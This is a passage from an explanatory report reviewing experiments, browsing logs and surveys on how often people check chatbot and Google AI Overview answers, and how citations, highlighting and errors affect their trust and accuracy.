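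The rule can accommodate these findings, because text that feels checked lowers a person's estimate of *p* while the real *p* stays the same. But like foraging theory, the rule is hard to test if researchers fill in people's estimates afterwards to explain what they did. Researchers can avoid this by asking people for their estimates before they decide whether to check, or by setting the effort required and the rewards themselves, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. The rule is also a better guide to what people should do than to how they think, since some people may act on an answer without ever considering a check.

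### When errors are rare

The rule also treats *q* as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything. Someone who has opened 50 cited pages without finding a mistake may only skim the next one. Irons and colleagues explain the poor results with AI explanations by citing research on automation, in which people given a recommended decision became complacent, lost track of the details and were less able to notice errors. In their own study, 30% of the answers were wrong, so they did not test the effect of rare errors. People may do worse with a chatbot that seldom makes mistakes.

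People may not notice that their checks have become less effective. All three groups in the experiment were about equally sure of their judgements, with average ratings of 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, although one group caught far fewer errors than the others.

In the appointment example, this could make checking take more time than it saves. Suppose the person still spends three minutes on every answer but catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%. The average time lost per question rises from 4.2 minutes to 6.6, which is more than the 6.0 minutes lost by never checking. They would do better to check only the answers most likely to be wrong. If they could still catch 80% of errors in those, checking only the answers with informative hedges would reduce the average loss to 3.3 minutes per question, half the loss from checking every answer and catching 40% of errors.

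## Are people who use a chatbot faster, and are they wrong more often?

In most experiments, people finish sooner with a chatbot than with a search engine and get about as many answers right. But when the chatbot is wrong, they tend to be wrong too. The best evidence comes from experiments that assign people to a tool at random, because people who choose a chatbot may differ from those who choose search, or may ask different questions.

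The models in these experiments are older than the ones people use now. The earliest experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and one from August 2026 used gpt-5-mini. We can't infer much about today's chatbots from 2023 error rates, but what people do when an answer is wrong probably changes more slowly.

### Choosing a delivery vehicle

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, recruited 90 Americans to play the owner of a delivery business. Each participant made five choices between two SUVs. The correct choice was the SUV with more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered each query in text, without access to earlier ones. Both groups could make up to ten queries per choice.

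The table gives the results from the later version of the study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Query complexity is the number of vehicles and measurements a query mentions, plus one if it asks for the calculation.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Query complexity (maximum 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
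| Correct on the four routine choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the overall experience (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People who used the language model took half as long, and the small difference in accuracy on the routine choices could easily be due to chance. The fifth choice was the same for everyone and included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers picked this car because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made the 4Runner look smaller than the other vehicle when it was actually roomier.

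Of the 51 people with the language model, 27 chose the wrong vehicle, and all 27 had received a wrong answer. Most of them had made a single query, often by pasting in the question from the instructions. None of them asked about the wrong figure again, even though it was oddly small for a large SUV. The other 24 chose correctly and never saw the error, because they had received right answers, in some cases by putting the question in their own words.

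Afterwards, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable, although more than half of the people with the language model had been misled.

The experiment made the error hard to catch. The error came last, after four choices on which the tool was usually right, and repeating a query word for word returned the same text. Some participants complained that the tool gave no sources. A chatbot that cites web pages gives people more to check. Because the researchers chose a question the model was likely to get wrong, the 47% figure doesn't show how often people make mistakes in everyday use.

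### Marking the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check a language model's answers. All 120 participants used the model, this time for three choices. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because its output included the probability of each piece of text. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers colored red if their probability was 50% or lower and green if it was higher, and a third saw the text with only the red coloring.

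The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third choice. The answer to that query often contained a mistake, usually shown in red, and a second query would normally correct it.

On the third choice, 26% of people who saw plain text were right, compared with 58% who saw both colours and 53% who saw only red. Most of the improvement came from people who noticed the red figures and asked again. The next table shows how many of the people who asked for the whole comparison in their first query then made another useful query.

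| | Second choice, answer usually right | Third choice, answer usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighted text | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

With plain text, people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Colour highlighting made them check somewhat more often overall, and much more often when checking would help. Under the checking rule, the red highlighting raised people's estimate that the answer was wrong, while checking took only one more query and was likely to work. More than 40% of the people who saw highlighting still chose the wrong vehicle.

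These conditions were favourable because the red figures closely matched the errors. A model's confidence is often a poorer guide, especially on complex questions. In the experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans, Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain text changed people's reliance less than the two other aids they tested. Those participants had nothing to look up, so a warning could only make them reconsider.

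### Better results on average

In a larger experiment, reported in *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,503 Americans to ChatGPT or Google. Participants picked the best of three smartphones or three theme parks by set criteria, and they could visit other websites. ChatGPT users were faster and more often right, according to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*. Their advantage was especially large for theme parks, where the information was harder to find. On that task, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users.

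Only 12% of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73% of Google users. The other 88% of ChatGPT users could catch an error only from the conversation or what they already knew. ChatGPT was the better tool for this task on average, although 41% of its users picked the wrong theme park. These percentages combine cases where ChatGPT was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how many of its errors people caught.

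Other comparisons have found that chatbot users were faster but not clearly more accurate. Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, gave people three search tasks. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT users reported taking 11 minutes and 21 seconds in total, compared with 18 minutes and 45 seconds for Google users. The groups made a similar number of queries, but ChatGPT users wrote longer ones.

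*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews several other experiments and concludes that chatbots reduce effort but don't significantly improve results. In one, by Liang and colleagues, people used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They did equally well with both tools but felt more successful with the chatbot. If people judge a tool by how successful they felt, they may trust the chatbot more than its results justify.

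### Medical decisions

Asking a chatbot about symptoms is harder than asking it to compare two cars, because people may not know which details matter. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the public medical scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of the scenarios, one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and the other about a new mother who is constantly out of breath.

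Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used any other method they liked, and most chose a search engine.

According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified the medical condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots identified it less than 35% of the time, significantly less often than people using search tools (more than 40%). The chatbots alone recommended the right action in just over 56% of cases, while people using them chose it in about 44%, no better than people without a chatbot.

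Much of the loss came from how people described the problem. They tended to give information a little at a time and leave out details the model needed. Two participants with the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

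A published accuracy figure can therefore mislead people even when it is correct. Someone who reads that a chatbot identifies 95% of conditions may trust it that much with their own symptoms, but the figure applies to complete descriptions by doctors. The advice to rest in a dark room might look sensible even to a reader who checked it against a page about migraines, because the important detail was missing from the question.

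Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, which often mixed good advice with bad, and they sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Some errors therefore came from underreliance. Trusting the chatbot more would have helped in those cases but done harm in others.

The researchers ran the trial in late 2024 with participants who were not ill, so these percentages may not describe patients who use newer chatbots. Still, the models could already identify almost every condition in the scenarios, so better medical knowledge alone would have done little to close the gap.

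People with medical training don't always diagnose better with a language model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses. Those with a language model did not do significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. This may be because the students knew enough to describe a case well but not enough to diagnose it themselves.

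### What people learn along the way

People who search also learn from choosing and comparing pages, and they may need this knowledge to judge the next answer. Melumad and Yun tested whether chatbots reduce this learning in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In their abstract, which appears in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they argue that people develop shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary, even when the main facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine sources themselves.

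infoDOCKET (2025) reports that participants wrote advice after their research, and that 1,501 other people rated it without knowing which tool the writer had used. The raters found advice based on chatbot answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen. Students who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort than those who used Google, but explored the topic in less depth.

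A more recent experiment did not find this disadvantage. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot built on gpt-5-mini to research one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own view. The researchers expected chatbot users to list fewer new arguments and reason less well, but found no significant difference in either.

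Chatbot users also spent longer on the task, the opposite of what most earlier experiments found. This may be because a debate has no single answer to end the search. Someone comparing two SUVs can stop once the chatbot names one, but someone exploring a debate can keep asking questions.

This experiment is better evidence about recent chatbots than the older ones, but it doesn't show that the two tools are equally good for learning. If the groups were about the same size, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. People may already have known most of the arguments about school uniforms, which would leave little room for either tool to help. gpt-5-mini scored most of the responses, though its scores closely matched a researcher's on the samples both scored.

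In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) studied which effects last after people stop using the AI. They asked 961 Americans to judge whether claims in the news were true, then tested them again about ten days later without any tool. Two groups used Althea, a fact-checking system built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One group received a verdict with evidence, while the other explored the evidence with the system's guidance and got no verdict. A third group checked a claim in their usual way, and a fourth read unrelated news.

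| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance without a verdict | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own checking | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The AI groups did best at first and also gained the most confidence. Ten days later, they were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. The researchers assigned people to these three groups at random, so this part of the result is fairly reliable.

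The success of the people who did their own checking is less certain. The researchers recruited this group later, and only 46% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who came back may have been unusually diligent. They could also use any tool they normally would, so some may have asked a chatbot.

### The results side by side

The table compares the main experiments. Where it gives two figures, the first is for people using AI. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

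| Experiment | AI model | Speed with AI | Accuracy or learning | Accuracy where the AI tended to err | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, vehicles | GPT-3.5 | About twice as fast | 95% and 92% on routine choices | 47% and 93% | Similar ratings of reliability |
| Kaiser and colleagues, theme parks | ChatGPT | Faster | 59% and 39% | – | – |
| Bean and colleagues, medical conditions | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | – | Under 35% and over 40% | – | – |
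| Churina and colleagues, news claims | gpt-oss-120b | – | 84% and 73% | – | Rose most with AI |
| Yu and colleagues, familiar debates | gpt-5-mini | Slower | No clear difference | – | – |

The two experiments with the newest models suggest that AI can help people judge a claim on the spot, but doesn't always save time or teach them more than searching would. Neither experiment reports separate results for questions the AI got wrong. A field experiment on AI Overviews doesn't either, because it measured clicks and satisfaction.

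The direct comparison of what happens when the AI is wrong therefore comes from one question about a Toyota. Other research supports the general pattern but suggests people can do better when they have a source to check the AI's answers against. When Irons and colleagues gave people the full article behind an AI's answers, they caught 74% of the wrong answers.

### Why accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

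A person's accuracy depends on how often the source is right and how often the person corrects it when it is wrong. If *r* is the share of questions the source gets right, *d* is the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and the person never rejects a right answer, then

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*

Suppose the first page someone opens from a search engine is right 70% of the time, and comparing it with other pages lets them correct half of its errors. They end up with 85 right answers out of 100. Now suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, but the same person corrects only one in ten of its errors. They end up with 91 right answers, so they are wrong less often with the chatbot even though they catch a much smaller share of its errors.

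The gain disappears in subjects where the chatbot's errors are concentrated. In the earlier example, a chatbot was right on 97.5% of questions about settled facts and 60% of questions about recent events or local rules. If the person still corrects one error in ten, they will be right about 98% of the time on settled facts but only 64% of the time on the rest. If they would have been right 85% of the time on both using search, they do much worse with the chatbot on recent events and local rules. An experiment that reported only the averages of 91% and 85% would not show this loss.

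In the vehicle experiment, nobody corrected a wrong answer, so *d* was zero and people could not be more accurate than the tool. People with the search engine were right about 92% of the time, so a language model used this way would have to be right at least that often for its users to match them.

People may still accept more errors in exchange for speed. The language model saved 1.8 minutes per choice. If a wrong choice wasted an hour, this saving would make up for an error rate up to three percentage points higher. The error rate didn't clearly rise on the routine choices, but it rose by 46 points on the fifth choice, which was about the Toyota. The language model would therefore save time overall as long as fewer than about one question in 15 was like the Toyota question.

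## How often do people check answers in everyday use?

Browsing histories and saved conversations suggest that people seldom open the sources behind an AI answer. These records show what people do with their own questions, whereas in experiments they answer someone else's and know that researchers are watching. But the records don't capture checking that happens elsewhere, and they rarely show whether the answer was right.

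### A month of Google searches

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web pages that a panel of 900 American adults visited in March 2025. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. The table shows what panel members did next.

| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
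|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, about two-thirds of the total in both columns, people searched Google again or went to a site not on the results page. Some may have been checking the Overview. Others were probably rewording a query or moving on to something else, and a list of visited pages doesn't show who was doing which.

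Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, which people might click on less anyway. The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the type of query and each person's habits. However, the link between Overviews and ending the session was much weaker for queries that began with a question word. For these, the odds of ending the session were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high with an Overview as without one, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 times for other queries. People often stopped after asking a question even when Google showed no Overview.

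The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so the Overviews they analysed were not always the ones people had seen. They recorded only the first three sources in each Overview, so they missed clicks on any others. They may also have counted some clicks on ordinary results, because a cited page could appear in both places and they couldn't tell which link the person used. The true figure could be a few times higher, but it would still be small.

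"Ended the session" is a loose category too, because it includes anyone who left the browser for five seconds. Someone who read an Overview about ibuprofen and then phoned a pharmacist would count as having ended the session.

### Hiding the Overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment on people's ordinary searches to test whether Overviews cause them to click less. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there was one.

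The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. These results come from their April draft and exclude clicks on adverts.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview: clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that triggered an Overview: no click | 72% | 54% |
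| Other searches: clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: no click | 50% | 47% |

The two groups behaved alike when there was no Overview to hide, so the Overview very likely caused the difference in the other searches. Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimate of the effect slightly, to 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

Even with the Overview hidden, 54 of every 100 searches ended without a click. People may have found what they needed in Google's titles and snippets, or given up. Showing the Overview raised the number to 72, so about three-quarters of the zero-click searches on pages with an Overview would probably have ended without a click anyway.

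The two studies report very different click rates. On pages without an Overview, Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a result after 15% of visits, while Agarwal and Sen found that they did so after about half of searches. Chapekis and colleagues counted every visit to a results page and looked only at the next page the person opened, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted all the clicks that followed a search. The studies also sampled different kinds of people. Both found fewer clicks with Overviews, but neither gives a reliable figure for how often people click in general.

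Fewer clicks also don't necessarily mean less checking. People without an Overview usually open a page to get an answer, while people with one may already have an answer and open the page to check it. The experiment therefore shows that Overviews replace some reading of websites, not that they reduce checking. The lost reading could still matter. Someone who opens a health service's page on ibuprofen just to get an answer also sees who wrote the advice, and may come across a warning about kidney disease that they hadn't thought to look for.

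### Where the clicks went

The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. In that position, they reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search and roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result. When the Overview was lower down, people clicked about as often whether or not they could see it. Google may place Overviews lower for different kinds of query, so position may not fully explain the difference. But the pattern resembles the preference for the first result in the eye-tracking experiments.

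People who saw Overviews might have made more searches if they often checked them by searching again. They made about 98 searches each in two weeks, five more than people with Overviews hidden, but that difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence about how often people check, because the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 20 searches and because an Overview could save one search while prompting another.

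About 8% of clicks came from citations inside Overviews. If that share applies to searches that triggered an Overview, people opened roughly three cited pages per 100 of these searches. When people visited a website, they stayed about as long and left immediately about as often in both groups, so there is no sign that the visits people still made with Overviews were more careful.

Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information and their comfort with AI tools. When Google showed Overviews, people with higher trust made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid Overviews, the gap was about 0.02. This pattern is consistent with trust making people more willing to accept an Overview, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

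The result for comfort with AI tools was clearer. Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable with the tools and 0.15 among the rest. The reduction was also larger among people over 37 than among younger people.

### Satisfaction and AI Mode

At the end of the two weeks, both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews reduce visits to websites without measurably improving the search experience.

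The experiment does not show whether people ended up with correct beliefs. The registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time spent, how quickly people left websites, and a survey of their opinions. None of these would show that someone had the wrong voter registration deadline. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy because people who don't notice an error, like many in the vehicle experiment, have no reason to be dissatisfied.

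The ratings also covered all of a person's searches, and only about 42% of those triggered an Overview. A few bad or very helpful answers would hardly have changed someone's opinion of two weeks of using Google.

The remaining 295 participants got AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search, whenever they searched. They clicked through to other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, and 70% of their searches ended without a click, compared with 60%. Their click rate was lower even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the number of clicks per search.

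People in this group were also less satisfied, with average ratings of about 3 out of 5. Many dropped out or installed another extension to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so the true ratings may be lower. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat these results as exploratory. Still, the group that clicked least was also the least satisfied, so a low click rate may not mean that people got what they wanted. AI Mode users could also ask follow-up questions, some of which may have been checks that the click counts leave out.

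### Questioning the chatbot

Saved conversations record follow-up questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to contribute them. The most recent exchanges are from October 2025.

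Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the replies. A reply qualified for the analysis if the chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that could be checked and the user had responded to it. The model then gave each qualifying reply one of three labels:

- Checking: the user asked for evidence or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?"
- Challenging: the user disputed the answer or offered a correction.
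- Accepting: the user carried on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying replies. This is far more often than people opened a source cited in an Overview, but the two rates have different denominators. Including the replies that did not qualify lowers the 28.7% to 21.6%. Neither figure counts answers that got no reply. If every conversation ended with one such answer, users would have checked or challenged only about 18% of all answers. The analysis also excludes conversations with a single answer, so the real share may be lower still.

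The data don't include checks made outside the conversation, such as clicks on sources or other browsing, so they understate how often people check. Someone who looks up the chatbot's claim in a leaflet, finds that it is right and asks the next question counts as accepting the answer. The data also don't show which answers were wrong, so a user who challenges an answer might be correcting an error or rejecting a right answer.

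The checks users do make are often weak. Asking "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the same chatbot. Asking for a source is more useful, but only if the user opens it.

The labels are reasonably accurate, as far as anyone has tested them. In a sample, one reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody has measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, or whether a second reviewer would agree with the first.

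### Many mentions of authority, few links

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the qualifying answers contained phrases invoking research, experts, reports or another outside authority, while only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Answers with such phrases were hardly more likely than others to include an address. A reader who sees "according to the agency's official notice" may feel that the claim has a source, but without a link they still have to find the notice to check it.

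The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers found the phrases by pattern matching, and when the reviewer checked a small sample of matches, only about two-thirds were judged correct. If the same proportion holds for all the matches, the 31.9% falls to about 21%. Saved conversations can also lose links and source panels that users saw. In the records from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached, and some of these may originally have had one.

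Checking and challenging were each about 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely, relative to accepting, when an answer contained a link. But sceptical users may have asked for the links, so this doesn't show that links make people sceptical. Signs of uncertainty in an answer had a much weaker association with checking or challenging.

### A few sceptical conversations

Conversations varied widely around the 28.7% average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Chance alone would produce far fewer such conversations. If every user had a 28.7% chance of questioning each answer, only about 3% of five-exchange conversations would have four or more checks or challenges, and longer conversations would reach 70% even less often.

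Across all conversations, users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of that difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. This suggests that some people, topics or chatbots produce a lot of questioning throughout a conversation, rather than that finding a problem makes people warier. In longer conversations, an increase of about three or four points remained.

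Highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). Under the checking rule, one possible reason is that technical errors are easier to detect. Someone who tries a technical fix often finds out at once whether it works, while nothing alerts a writer to a wrong date in an essay. Chatbots may also be wrong more often on some types of task than others, and these figures don't separate that effect from ease of checking.

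### When judging accuracy is the task

Perhaps people open few sources because they aren't thinking about accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) tested this by asking 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity, and judge how accurate the answers were. The students got no instructions about references.

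Students in one study rarely checked the references in chatbots' answers. They did so most with ChatGPT, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Even so, they rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, including answers from Qwen, whose references had scored lowest for accuracy in a separate part of the study.

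Ouyang and Narechania infer from this that students judged answers by how plausible they sounded. It may also reflect the questions, one of which was why leaves change colour in autumn. Students who already knew the answer had little reason to open a page, and being wrong had no consequences for them. The rates are also hard to translate into checks per answer. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if 12% is the share of references that students clicked, they opened about one page per answer, which would be quite diligent.

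The study had only 12 participants and used chatbots from July 2025, so it can't establish how often people in general open references. It does suggest that asking people to assess accuracy isn't enough to make them open most of the sources they are shown.

### What people say about AI summaries

Surveys cover far more of the population, but they record opinions and memories. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults said they saw AI summaries at least sometimes in August 2026. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy notes that summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

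In the previous year's survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, only 20% of people who had seen the summaries found them extremely or very useful, while 52% found them somewhat useful. About half (53%) had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. In a YouGov survey of Americans, about one in five considered AI summaries more trustworthy than traditional results, and 33% considered them less trustworthy.

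These cautious attitudes are compatible with the browsing data from the same year, in which people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. People who distrust Overviews may skip them and go straight to the ordinary results, which would not count as clicking on a cited source. Others may distrust Overviews in general but accept one about a shop's opening hours because a mistake would do little harm.

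People also use search to check claims. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that seven in ten American adults at least sometimes get news from search engines, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it is true. Most of them now see AI summaries there, so someone who searches to check a claim may end up reading another AI answer.

Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Many of these users therefore know that chatbots make mistakes. But the figure doesn't show how many errors they missed, and it may include accurate information they mistook for errors.

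### Did the answer suffice, or did errors slip through?

The low click rates could mean that people had what they needed. A summary of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, takes this view, saying that users were content with the answers on Google's page and saw no need to visit the source. The low rates could also mean that people accepted wrong answers because nothing made them look further.

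Click rates alone don't show whether people check the answers that are wrong. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people opened at least one page after 28 of every 100 searches that triggered an Overview. Suppose, for illustration, that five of every 100 Overviews answer the question wrongly. With that same click rate, people could have opened a page, and so had a chance to catch the error, after all five wrong Overviews or after none of them. If their clicks had nothing to do with whether the Overview was right, they would have opened a page after one or two of the five.

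The limit is tighter for cited sources, because if people open one in only 1% of visits, they can catch at most one of the five errors that way, however well they choose which answers to check. A cited page might also repeat the error, as one did for Jake Paul's boxing match.

Several findings favour the first reading. More than half of the searches ended without a click even when the extension had hidden the Overview, so not clicking is normal on Google. Many searches are about minor things, where checking would often take more time than it saves. The cited pages also support most claims in Overviews, so most skipped checks would have confirmed what people had read.

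The evidence for the second reading comes mainly from experiments. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, people shown plain text were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. If people are equally unselective on Google, most wrong Overviews go unchecked. More than half of the Overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit had an unsupported claim, which readers can rarely discover from the cited pages because they so seldom click on them. Many of those claims may still be true, though, or irrelevant to what the person wanted to know.

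Satisfaction fits both readings equally well, since people are satisfied with a right answer and with a wrong one that they believe.

Both readings can also be true, for different searches. People may be right to accept nearly all the Overviews they see and still accept most of the wrong ones. How much harm this does depends on which questions the errors affect, and overall click rates combine searches about film times with searches about drug interactions. If people opened sources much more often for questions about drugs than for questions about films, that would suggest they check more when the stakes are higher. Agarwal and Sen planned to compare query types, but their April draft does not yet include the results.

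Even that comparison would not show whether people caught the errors. To find out, researchers would have to know which Overviews were wrong and ask people afterwards what they believed. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's could do both by picking out searches with a known answer, such as a registration deadline, and then asking the user a short question.

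## Do citations prompt checking or replace it?

A citation makes an AI answer easier to check, because the reader can open a page instead of searching for one. But it also looks like evidence that the answer is sound, so the reader may see less need to check.

In the earlier example of a government office appointment, a three-minute check was worthwhile if the answer had more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong. If a link shortens the check to one minute, that threshold falls to about 2%. But suppose the person thought the answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, and seeing the link reassures them enough to lower that estimate to 1%. They will stop checking, even though checking is now faster.

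Some reassurance may be justified, since an answer backed by a good source is more likely to be right. The important question is whether citations help people accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones.

### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address on hover. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got addresses picked at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

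Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but an increase of 0.13 could be due to chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

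Most people could not have known that their citations were random, because they looked at the addresses for fewer than 10% of answers. When they looked at random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average. Those ratings would lower the overall average for random citations by only about 0.07 points, a quarter of the gap between random and relevant citations. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group or the questions they asked.

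In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers from an early version of Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Each person saw the answers presented in one of six ways, chosen at random. After each answer, people rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was on a seven-point scale, and the average was their trust score. The table compares five of the presentations with the sixth, a plain AI answer without links.

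| Presentation | Trust | Willingness to share | Seconds spent per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 |
| With highlighting for certainty | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 |
| With the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 |
| With an explanation of how Google's AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 |
| Labelled as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 |

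Links raised trust by a small but statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.03). The increase was larger among people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology and Democrats. How often people used AI made no clear difference. The helpfulness figures had little effect on average, but people trusted answers with low figures 0.21 points less than answers with high ones.

### Links that do not work

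Li and Aral also tested whether people noticed bad links. For seven of the nine queries, they replaced one link in some of the answers, using a broken link for five queries and a link to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. However, they replaced only one link per answer, so an answer could still have good links. Their experiment shows that people tend to miss a bad link among others, but not that they would trust an answer just as much if all its links were bad.

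The researchers left the other two queries out of this comparison because Google's answers and references were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". That title should have alerted readers to the mistake, yet this was one of only three queries where links clearly raised trust.

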